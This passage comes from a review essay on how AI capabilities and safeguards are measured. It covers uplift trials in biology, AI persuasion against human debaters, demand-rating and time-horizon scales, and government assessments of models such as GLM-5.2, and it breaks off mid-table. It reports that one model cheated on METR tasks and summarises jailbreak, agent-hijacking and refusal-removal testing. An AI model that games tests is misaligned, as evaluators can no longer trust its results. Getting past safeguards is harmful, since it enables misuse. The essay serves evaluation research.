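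The clearest signs of uplift were in partial progress. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Novices who were further along after eight weeks might have finished by week twelve, but the trial was too short to test this.

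Hong and colleagues conclude that an average uplift above about 2.6 times per task is unlikely. That conclusion applies to novices with four hours of training in using models, and to the models of mid-2025, but not to skilled prompters or newer models. The trial also left out buying materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one continuous project, and its DNA assembly was simpler than it would be in practice. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

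### Written questions and physical work

Zhang and colleagues tested uplift with models from the same period, but on a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. With models, their average on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. On a molecular biology test, the assisted novices scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%.

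The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, a result that includes 47 other participants who did programming and longer tasks. The 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%.

A novice can copy a model's answer on a written test, but laboratory work also requires keeping cells uncontaminated, recognising whether they look healthy and noticing when the advice is wrong. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and participants with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

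Poor use of the models probably also explains part of the gap. In the computer study, models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so people were sometimes replacing good answers with worse ones. In the laboratory, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for analysis. But heavier use didn't predict success in cell culture, which counts against the simple explanation that participants should have asked more questions.

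Uplift also depends on what the control group has. For one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper that describes the key method. The advantage of having models disappeared. Participants averaged 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, although a mistake in the instructions and some refusals by models also affected this task. If finding the paper is the hard part for a real attacker, this comparison understates what a model adds.

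### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

For persuasion, researchers have compared AI with much stronger human opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy issues in a text chat with either an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the chat. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, so the researchers could subtract any change not caused by persuasion.

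The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay and preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24, three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
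| 19 professional canvassers | £140, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | £30, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30, about 16 hours of paid preparation | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the groups could also win bonuses, up to £1,000 for the best persuader in every group except the ordinary workers. The debaters chose the issues. For coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier chats. They improved by one point, which was not statistically significant. AI still led every group, but its lead over ordinary workers, the cheapest baseline, was twice its lead over the coached debaters.

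The researchers then tested whether the conditions were fair. AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). This restricted comparison is better for judging whether AI argues better within the same limits. The unrestricted one is more relevant to a campaign deciding whether to replace its staff, because the campaign would have no reason to slow AI down. However, the unrestricted comparison may slightly favour AI, because the chat software stopped people from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply.

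In a final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7-pence difference between Claude and the canvassers is more precise, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

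These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy discussions, AI's effect on the people who answered again had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. All the chats were written and between strangers, so the results may not apply to a doorstep conversation or a message from a friend.

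The persuasion study's result is much firmer than the laboratory trial's, mainly because each group of persuaders held about 1,000 conversations and each conversation produced a number on a scale. The laboratory trial had nine successes in total. But Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who couldn't consult a model during a chat, so the study doesn't measure how much access to AI would help a human canvasser.

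### How quickly the results age

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, based on average attendance. The last session was in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial and participants got access to both, which changed the treatment.

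An expert baseline lasts longer, because the experts' score on a fixed set of questions doesn't change when a new model appears. But it becomes less useful once every model has passed it. All the models in OpenAI's card scored above the 40% human average on virology questions, so that average couldn't help tell them apart. McCaslin and colleagues accept this as a reason to leave out a human baseline, provided the developer offers another way to interpret the score.

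One alternative is to compare a new model with existing ones. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. On most of the biological tests, it found another downloadable model that scored about as well or better, and concluded that the release was unlikely to advance what such models could do. OpenAI also judged separately that the model fell below the company's threshold for high risk. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each developer shows only that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, the danger can grow with every release without any single release looking like a large step. They suggest instead asking a panel of experts to agree on which scores would be worrying. This gives a fixed reference point but depends on the experts' judgement about tasks that perhaps nobody has tried.

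Control groups are also getting harder to set up. Zhang and colleagues had to turn off the AI summaries in Google's search results, and Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network. Even so, four of the 76 people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary search, fewer people would otherwise be using the internet without AI. A trial with an internet-only control group measures what AI as a whole adds, but a developer about to release a model needs to know what it adds to the models already available. To measure that, the control group would need access to last year's models, and the trial would need even more people because the difference between the groups would probably be smaller.

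## Scales tied to task demands, the human population and human working time

A human baseline helps interpret scores only on the test those people took. If a model beats virologists on a virology test but loses to security professionals on a hacking test, the model may be better at virology, the virology questions may be easier, or the virologists may have been less skilled in their field than the security professionals were in theirs. To put different subjects on one scale, researchers have rated what each task demands, estimated what share of humanity could do it, and timed people doing it. These scales have reference points outside the group of models being tested, whereas item response theory derives its scale from the models' own answers.

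### Rating what an item demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate every item on 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to "5+". Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences.

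The other two scales record how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need to complete it, because a designer can make an item harder without requiring more skill. For example, ten simple additions marked as a single item give more chances to slip than one addition, but they require no more mathematics. A separate number, from 0 to 100%, records how hard the answer is to guess (75% for a multiple-choice question with four options).

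A written rubric for each scale describes the levels and gives three example items per level. Zhou and colleagues want a level to mean the same on every scale. Roughly, an item belongs at level 2 if 95% of random groups of 100 people would include someone who gets it right, at level 3 if the groups need 1,000 people, and so on. By the rule of three, about 3% of people would pass a level 2 item, and about three in 10,000 would pass a level 4 item. Zhou and colleagues used this as a rule of thumb for writing the rubrics and did not get these rates from testing people.

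In one psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The person being tested has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this test might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for working with quantities.

GPT-4o rated each item on each scale by reasoning step by step from the rubric and giving a whole number. The 16,108 items came from 20 benchmarks, including law exams, Olympiad mathematics and chemistry problems, and needed 289,944 ratings.

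To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each item. They discussed any item on which they differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means ratings as scattered as random ones. The index measures only how close the ratings are, so if nearly all items sit at one level, raters can agree closely without being able to recognise the higher levels. Verbal expression had one of the two best agreement figures, 0.94, but few of its items are demanding.

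*ADELE technical blog*, by members of the same team, explains that they chose the abilities in advance instead of deriving them from models' results. This keeps the list stable when new models arrive, but the list depends on judgement, and some scales overlap. Ratings for forming new concepts correlated above 0.8 with those on two other scales.

### From ratings to an ability profile

To estimate a model's ability in natural science, Zhou and colleagues first discard items that might be hard for some other reason. At level 3, for example, they keep only items that demand level 3 in natural science and no more than level 3 of anything else. They then calculate the share of items the model passes at each level and fit a logistic curve to those shares. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. They repeat this for all 18 scales to produce an ability profile.

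Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, passed 62% of the 3,785 items left for natural science, and its ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 items would lower its pass rate to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because it would still pass the same share of items at each level. Models that take different items can therefore still get comparable abilities, provided that the items are rated correctly.

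A profile can also suggest why a model fails. Suppose a question about a failed experiment demands level 3 knowledge of biology and level 1 logic. If a model with level 2 biology and level 4 logic fails, it probably lacks the knowledge. A model with level 4 biology and level 2 logic exceeds both demands and is more likely to pass. This matters to a tester worried about biological weapons, because the first model might become dangerous if somebody gave it a textbook containing the missing knowledge.

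The method works less well for models that rarely fail. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models tested, passed 84% of the items, and on some scales the best models still passed more than half of the items at level 5, so their abilities lie beyond the end of those scales. To make the fitted curve come down, Zhou and colleagues add an assumed point at level 20 with a pass rate of zero and give it half the weight in the fit. Ability estimates for newer, more capable models would depend on that assumption even more. The researchers propose a second set of rubrics to divide the items now marked "5+" into levels from 5 to 10 and above, but the collection has few such items.

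### Predicting success on new tasks

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a program called a random forest to predict from an item's 19 numbers whether the model would pass. They compared it with a small language model trained to make the same prediction from the item's text, and with a random forest that used only an average of numbers representing the meanings of the item's words. The table shows how often each method gave a higher chance of success to an item the model passed than to one it failed. Random guessing would score 0.5.

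| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Language model reading the text | Word averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings were most useful on unfamiliar benchmarks, where predictions are most valuable. Probabilities predicted from the ratings were off by about four percentage points on average there, compared with 12 for the language model. But a score of 0.75 means that in a quarter of pairs of one passed and one failed item, the program gave the failed item the better chance. The ratings' advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks also varied between models. Predictions from the ratings scored 0.83 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.74 for the language model's predictions, but only 0.710 compared with 0.704 for o1. Developers would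 now want predictions for models like o1, which are trained to reason at length before answering.

(Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* lists a version of the study that appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The figures here are from the 2025 preprint.)

In principle, demand ratings could help predict how a model would do on tasks too dangerous to run. Voudouris and colleagues proposed extrapolating from harmless tasks that share the relevant structure, and a demand profile is one way to specify that structure. A tester could rate the demands of each step in making a pathogen, then check how the model does on harmless items with similar demands.

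The published evidence doesn't cover that. Zhou and colleagues used questions with one checkable answer and left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones. They also dropped 0.9% of items because GPT-4o returned no usable rating, sometimes because OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged them. A benchmark of dangerous requests could lose a much larger share.

### The share of humanity that would succeed

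If levels on different scales don't mean the same thing, a model with an ability of 4 in comprehension and 3 in logic isn't necessarily better at comprehension. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to fix this by tying each level to the share of the world's population that would pass an item. If that share is p, the level is

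L = −log_B(p), so p = B^(−L)

Each step up the scale divides the share of people who would pass an item by the base B. With B = 10, one person in 10 would pass a level 1 item, one in 100 a level 2 item and one in 1,000 a level 3 item. With B = 2, the shares would be one in two, one in four and one in eight.

Suppose that B is 2 for comprehension and 10 for logic. The model then passes half of the comprehension items that one person in 16 would pass, and half of the logic items that one in 1,000 would pass. Converting both abilities to base 10 reverses their order, because comprehension falls from 4 to 1.2 while logic stays at 3.

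An ability of 3 on the converted scale doesn't mean that the model outperforms 99.9% of people. If everyone on Earth had the same one-in-1,000 chance of passing each level 3 item, a model that passed half of those items would outperform everyone.

To estimate B, the researchers needed to know how many people in the world would pass each item. They had results from five collections of tests, but none had been taken by a sample of the world's adults.

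| Source | Who took it | Items used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Schoolchildren aged about 9–10 and 13–14 in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests | About 97,000 people in the main sample, three quarters of them in the United States | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults in middle and older age | 13 |
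| ReliabilityBench | 189 people in the United States and Britain | 401 |

The researchers used five language models, with 27 wordings of each prompt, to estimate from a tested group's results how the world population would do. In one prompt, they described the PISA pupils, gave a question about the length of a man's stride, and reported that 19% of the pupils had answered it correctly. They then asked for the probability that a randomly chosen person in the world in 2025 would answer correctly, taking account of age, health, schooling and how much people forget after leaving school.

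### How well the extrapolation worked

Nobody has given these tests to the whole world, so the researchers checked the method on a smaller problem. They told a language model how one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, had done and asked it to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the test. The obvious alternative is to assume that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

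On ICAR, the language models' estimates were off by 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 for the unadjusted rates. On TIMSS, they were off by 12.1 to 16.4 points, compared with 12.9. The models also did worse at ranking the TIMSS questions by difficulty, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true rates, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted rates. The comparison is rough because the unadjusted figures are averages over separate groups. The language models' estimates therefore helped with a fairly uniform set of reasoning puzzles but probably not with school tests from many countries.

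The errors on TIMSS also varied between groups of countries. The correlation was about 0.59 in a cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 in one that included Singapore, South Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues see this as evidence that the method fails predictably as cultural distance from the models' training data grows. Even if they are right, a scale for the world's population has to work outside the English-speaking countries, where most people live.

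The language models' estimates for the world population also differed. On the UK Biobank questions, DeepSeek's estimates for the world differed from the participants' success rates by 18 points on average, and Grok's by 41. British adults may well do better than the world average, so neither difference is necessarily an error. But the two models' estimates must have been at least 23 points apart on average, so they can't both be close to the truth.

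The researchers used such estimates to fit a base for each group of scales.

| Scale | Fitted base B | Fall in the share who succeed between level 1 and level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 32 | About 33,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | About 5,000-fold |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 6.7 | About 300-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 130-fold |
| Forming concepts | 3.2 | About 32-fold |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | About 5-fold |
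| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | About 4-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | About 2-fold |

Even if these bases are far off, they are good evidence against treating the same level on two scales as equal. They are much weaker evidence for any exact conversion, because each fit uses the averages at no more than five levels. On the scale for how unusual an item is, the fitted line explained only 12% of the variation in those averages. On the scale for modelling other minds, the line sloped the wrong way, so harder items appeared easier.

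The scale is even less reliable at the top. With B = 10, only one person in 100,000 would pass a level 5 item, and a sample of 189 people is too small to distinguish that rate from one in 1,000. Expertise in virology or hacking is at least that rare in the general population, so the scale is least reliable for the skills that matter most for severe misuse.

### Measuring tasks in hours of human work

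METR's scale uses the time that a skilled person needs for a task. METR gives AI agents tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software, and fits a logistic curve to their successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls with each doubling of t. The agent has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, and METR calls h the 50% time horizon. The formula is the two-parameter curve of item response theory, except that task difficulty comes from timing people rather than from the models' results.

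*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, says that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that such a figure isn't how long an agent can work on its own. An agent might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes.

A manager who wants to hand over work without checking it needs a success rate above 50%, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. Success reaches 80% when β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals 1.39, so the 80% horizon depends on the slope β. The table shows two invented agents, both with a 50% horizon of four hours.

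| Chance of success | Length of task if β = 1 | Length of task if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 hours | 48 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 10% | 18 hours | 51 hours |

The agent with the gentler slope is less reliable on short tasks but more likely to succeed at very long ones. If failed attempts use few resources and leave no trace, an attacker could keep trying and so might care most about the bottom row.

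The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it. If one person took two hours and another took eight, the task counts as four hours. METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work fast. It thinks its figures are probably too high, because its testers were new to each task, unlike professionals working on their own projects. Leaving out people who failed could lower the figures, if those who gave up would have taken longest.

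### Why an hour of software isn't an hour of hacking

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours in software and two hours in cybersecurity. The agent may be worse at cybersecurity, or the gap may reflect who was timed on the tasks. If the software times came from average engineers and the cybersecurity times came from elite specialists who work twice as fast as an average professional, timing average professionals on both would give a horizon of four hours in each.

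The tasks can also differ in the feedback they give. Many hacking exercises end with a hidden code word, so an agent can check whether it has succeeded and keep trying until it does. A programmer fixing a fault often has no such signal. Equal horizons also wouldn't mean equal danger, since four hours of skilled hacking on a company's network can do more damage than four hours of tidying its code.

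The same problem arises within neighbouring fields. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a different benchmark and uses a language model's estimates of how long people would take. It warns that these estimates aren't directly comparable with METR's human times, which come from professional contractors with about five years' experience on average.

Growth rates are easier to compare than horizons. If the human time estimates for one subject are all double the true values, every model's horizon is doubled too, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time was roughly five months on WeirdML, against METR's figure of about seven. The similarity is encouraging, but the two series cover different years, and an error that grew with task length would also distort the growth rate.

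### Long tasks and cheating

METR's scale is weakest for long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the suite had 228 tasks, 31 of which took people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times with the previous suite, which had half as many long tasks. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the new suite as nearly saturated.

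In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The model's 50% time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the suite can measure reliably |

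METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. Excluding the cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

The disagreement between these values is partly statistical and partly about what cheating shows about a model's capability. The usual rule treats a model that cheats on a task as unable to do it honestly, though it may be able to. If GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks it could have completed honestly, 11.3 hours understates its capability, and an equally capable model that cheated less would score higher. Counting cheating as success can overstate capability, because finding a flaw in the scoring may take much less skill than doing the task.

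### Propensities and safeguards

Apart from such accidents, all three scales measure only capability. None of the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues rated tests a safeguard, and a refusal would count as a wrong answer.

*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the study's co-authors, describes an extension to propensities as particularly exciting. This would need a different kind of rubric, because a rater would have to judge how strongly the situation pushes the model toward a behavior and what range of responses is acceptable. The items in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* already include such ranges.

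The world's population would be an awkward standard for measuring a propensity. Researchers could estimate what share of people would lie to keep a job and place a model on that scale. But a model that lies no more often than the average person could still do a great deal of harm if it talks to millions of people a day.

Working time is easier to apply to safeguards, because testers can record how long skilled attackers need to break one. A longer time is better here, unlike a longer time horizon for hacking, which is more worrying. The result would also depend on the attackers as much as on the safeguard. If one attacker published a working method, the next might need only a few minutes, even if the model hadn't changed.

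## How official and industry evaluators compare models in practice

Government institutes often have to assess a new model within weeks of its release. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on 16 June 2026. By 8 July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had compared it with leading American and Chinese models. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model at its release, and about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

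### What a gap in points means

For its overall ranking, CAISI used the one-parameter formula from item response theory, in which the chance of passing a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. It fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, and fitted a separate scale for hacking. Abilities are in points, and 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. For two models D points apart,

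odds for the stronger model = odds for the weaker model × 10^(D/400)

A gap of 200 points multiplies the odds by √10, or about 3.16. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task (odds of 1 to 1), the stronger model's odds are about 3.16 to 1, or a 76% chance.

| Weaker model's chance | Stronger by 100 points | Stronger by 200 points | Stronger by 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
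| 10% | 16% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 64% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% | 99% |

CAISI had used the same method in May for another downloadable Chinese model. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has 999 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, each with a margin of error of just under 30. According to the formula, Opus should be better at every task. The table shows both models' scores from that report alongside GLM-5.2's from July.

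| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 46% | 32% | 39% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another programming language | 60% | 44% | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 63% | 46% | Not reported |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad science problems | 72% | 74% | 75% |
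| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 94% | 96% | 98% |

Opus had about twice, not three times, DeepSeek's odds of success on the hacking challenges, PortBench and the puzzles. Averaging explains at least part of the smaller gap, because both models pass the easiest tasks and fail the hardest, which narrows the difference in their totals. DeepSeek's higher scores in mathematics and on FrontierScience are harder to explain by a single ability, although most of those leads are small enough to be due to chance.

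DeepSeek's 32% on the hacking challenges is partly a prediction. CAISI ran the model on only some of the 285 challenges and used item response theory to estimate its results on the rest. That works if the same challenges are hard for DeepSeek as for other models. If DeepSeek is unusually good or bad at the kinds of challenge it didn't take, the estimate will be too low or too high. DeepSeek's score is the only one in the July table without a margin of error. The scale is also based on 35 models, and Jiang and colleagues found that some common ways of fitting such scales become unreliable with few models and many items.

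### Test conditions that change a score

CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent program, a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. It adapted the program for ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. It also gave every model the same limit on tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The limit was 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and the hacking challenges, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified.

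The weights differ because writing costs more than reading. Written tokens count in full, new text the model reads counts at 23%, and all text sent to the model, including repeats, counts at another 2%. For example, an agent might write 200,000 tokens and read 1 million new ones, but receive 10 million in total because the software resends the conversation at each step. It would then have used 200,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 630,000 weighted tokens.

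Other conditions differed between models. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings for GLM-5.2, including its standing instructions and the randomness of its output. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers but used the American ones through cloud services. It chose a version of GLM-5.2 that stores its numbers with 8 bits instead of 16 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. Using 8 bits makes a model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate.

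To check for faults in this setup, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test. A badly configured model would probably have scored lower. The check can't show whether the published results were too high. If Z.ai had trained the model on those public questions, CAISI's copy would produce the same inflated scores.

Prompt wording changed scores by more than the gaps between some models. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai with instructions to give an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence level. It contains no mathematical advice, but scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2's 97.8% on SMT 2025 was the second highest of the five models in the July table. A drop of 5% would have put it last, below Mythos Preview, a much more capable Anthropic model that scored 95.0%.

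CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its standing instructions, agent program and token budget. If a buyer compares CAISI's score for one model with a developer's score for another, the difference may therefore come from the test setups rather than the models.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object to the simple agent program. They argue that a fair comparison would let each model use the software and prompts it works best with, because developers train models to work in products such as Claude Code. Their objection is strongest if the aim is to measure a model's best performance. But if each model runs in different software, a better score may come from the software rather than the model, and CAISI's design removes that explanation. A buyer who has already chosen an agent program would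 learn most from tests in that program.

### Filters off for capability, on for safeguards

CAISI tested some American models both with and without the companies' system-level filters. It measured capability using versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters switched off to reduce refusals. It measured safeguards by testing GPT-5.5 and several Opus models with the filters on, as the public gets them. All the models kept their trained refusals in both kinds of test, so a model's capability score could still be too low if it refused a task.

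The Chinese models had no additional filters in either test, because someone who downloads a model would not have any. The safeguard results therefore compare a filtered American service with an unfiltered Chinese download. This reflects the choice an attacker faces, but it doesn't show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably. Anyone who downloads a model can also remove its refusals with further training, so NIST describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

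The cyber safeguard test consists of 30 single-message requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or evading security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. With so few requests, small differences between models could easily be due to chance. A model that answered three of the 30 would have an answer rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%. One that answered nine would have a rate of 30%, with an interval of about 15% to 49%.

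CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the most effective one. Picking the best of many can make an attack look stronger than it is. If each jailbreak had a true success rate of 10%, independent of the others, the best of the 30 would still succeed on about 22% of the 30 requests by chance. A tester can avoid this by choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and measuring it on another. CAISI did this in its test of agent hijacking, where none of 31 public attacks took over GLM-5.2, but it doesn't mention a separate set for the jailbreaks.

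A jailbroken model can also comply with a request but give little help. CAISI measured detail by counting the relevant keywords in each response, and found that the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's responses to the cyber requests less detailed. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models and gave more detail. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were accurate, so a detailed answer would count the same whether it was right or wrong.

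The 30 requests don't cover attackers who leave their purpose unstated. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building an attack step by step but have no openly malicious wording, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. With only ten tasks, a true refusal rate of up to about 26% is still plausible. Together, the two tests suggest that GLM-5.2's cyber safeguards, which look fairly strong on the first test alone, depend heavily on how a user describes the task.

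### Developers' rankings and official ones

Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best downloadable model for coding, but found that it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't have trained on its tasks. On the public SWE-bench Verified, the gap was only about four points.

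Either training on public questions or a real weakness at the one skill PortBench tests could explain the difference between the two benchmarks. Z.ai published no results for hacking, agent hijacking or safeguards, so there was no developer ranking to compare with CAISI's on those subjects.

The disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro was larger. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. NIST's CAISI found it closer to GPT-5 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI had committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them. That protects against one kind of bias, but people still had to decide which benchmarks to include and how much weight to give each one.

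CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects and to each benchmark within a subject. Applying that rule to the nine benchmarks used to test DeepSeek gives the hacking challenges and the abstract puzzles a fifth of the weight each, and PortBench a tenth. These three tests, on which DeepSeek did worst, make up half the total. Brand and Lambert single out the same three, noting that CAISI extrapolated one of the scores, that outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and that CAISI scored the puzzles differently from the public leaderboard.

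Other indexes give a smaller or steadier gap. According to Brand and Lambert, Epoch AI's capabilities index shows open models three to seven months behind closed ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's finding that the gap is widening with an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, where it has stayed roughly constant. (The Decoder also suspects CAISI of a political agenda, but offers no evidence that one affected the results.)

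CAISI's margins of error don't capture this disagreement. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points on the May scale, 460 more than DeepSeek. If the American frontier took eight months to gain those 460 points, it rose by about 57 points a month. DeepSeek's margin of 28 points either way then amounts to about two weeks, while the choice of index changes the estimated lag by months. Even Brand and Lambert disagree, since Lambert believes the closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

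The July report has no results for abstract puzzles and adds ExploitBench, so points in the May and July charts aren't directly comparable. Error bars can also mislead when reports define them differently. In the GLM-5.2 report, the bars on the ExploitBench chart show one standard error. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published with the UK's AI Security Institute, the bars show 95% intervals, which are about twice as long for the same data.

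Outsiders depend on CAISI for results from its private tests, and those results have become harder to get. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre had stopped publishing its research by November. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could lead to altered or muted findings.

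### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate gives each chatbot a grade instead of a place on a capability scale. Its twelve hazard categories fall into three groups. Five involve physical harm: violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Another five cover non-violent crime, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. For the last two, sexual content and specialised advice, whether an answer is acceptable depends on the product.

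Version 1.0, from December 2024, has about 12,000 prompts for official grading, which are hidden so that models can't memorise them. Developers can use a similar number of practice prompts to improve their models. Several language models judge the answers. The grade depends mostly on how a system's rate of unsafe answers compares with that of a reference system MLCommons built from small open models. The table shows the grading rules and applies them to two invented reference rates.

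| Grade | Rule | Reference fails 2% | Reference fails 1% |
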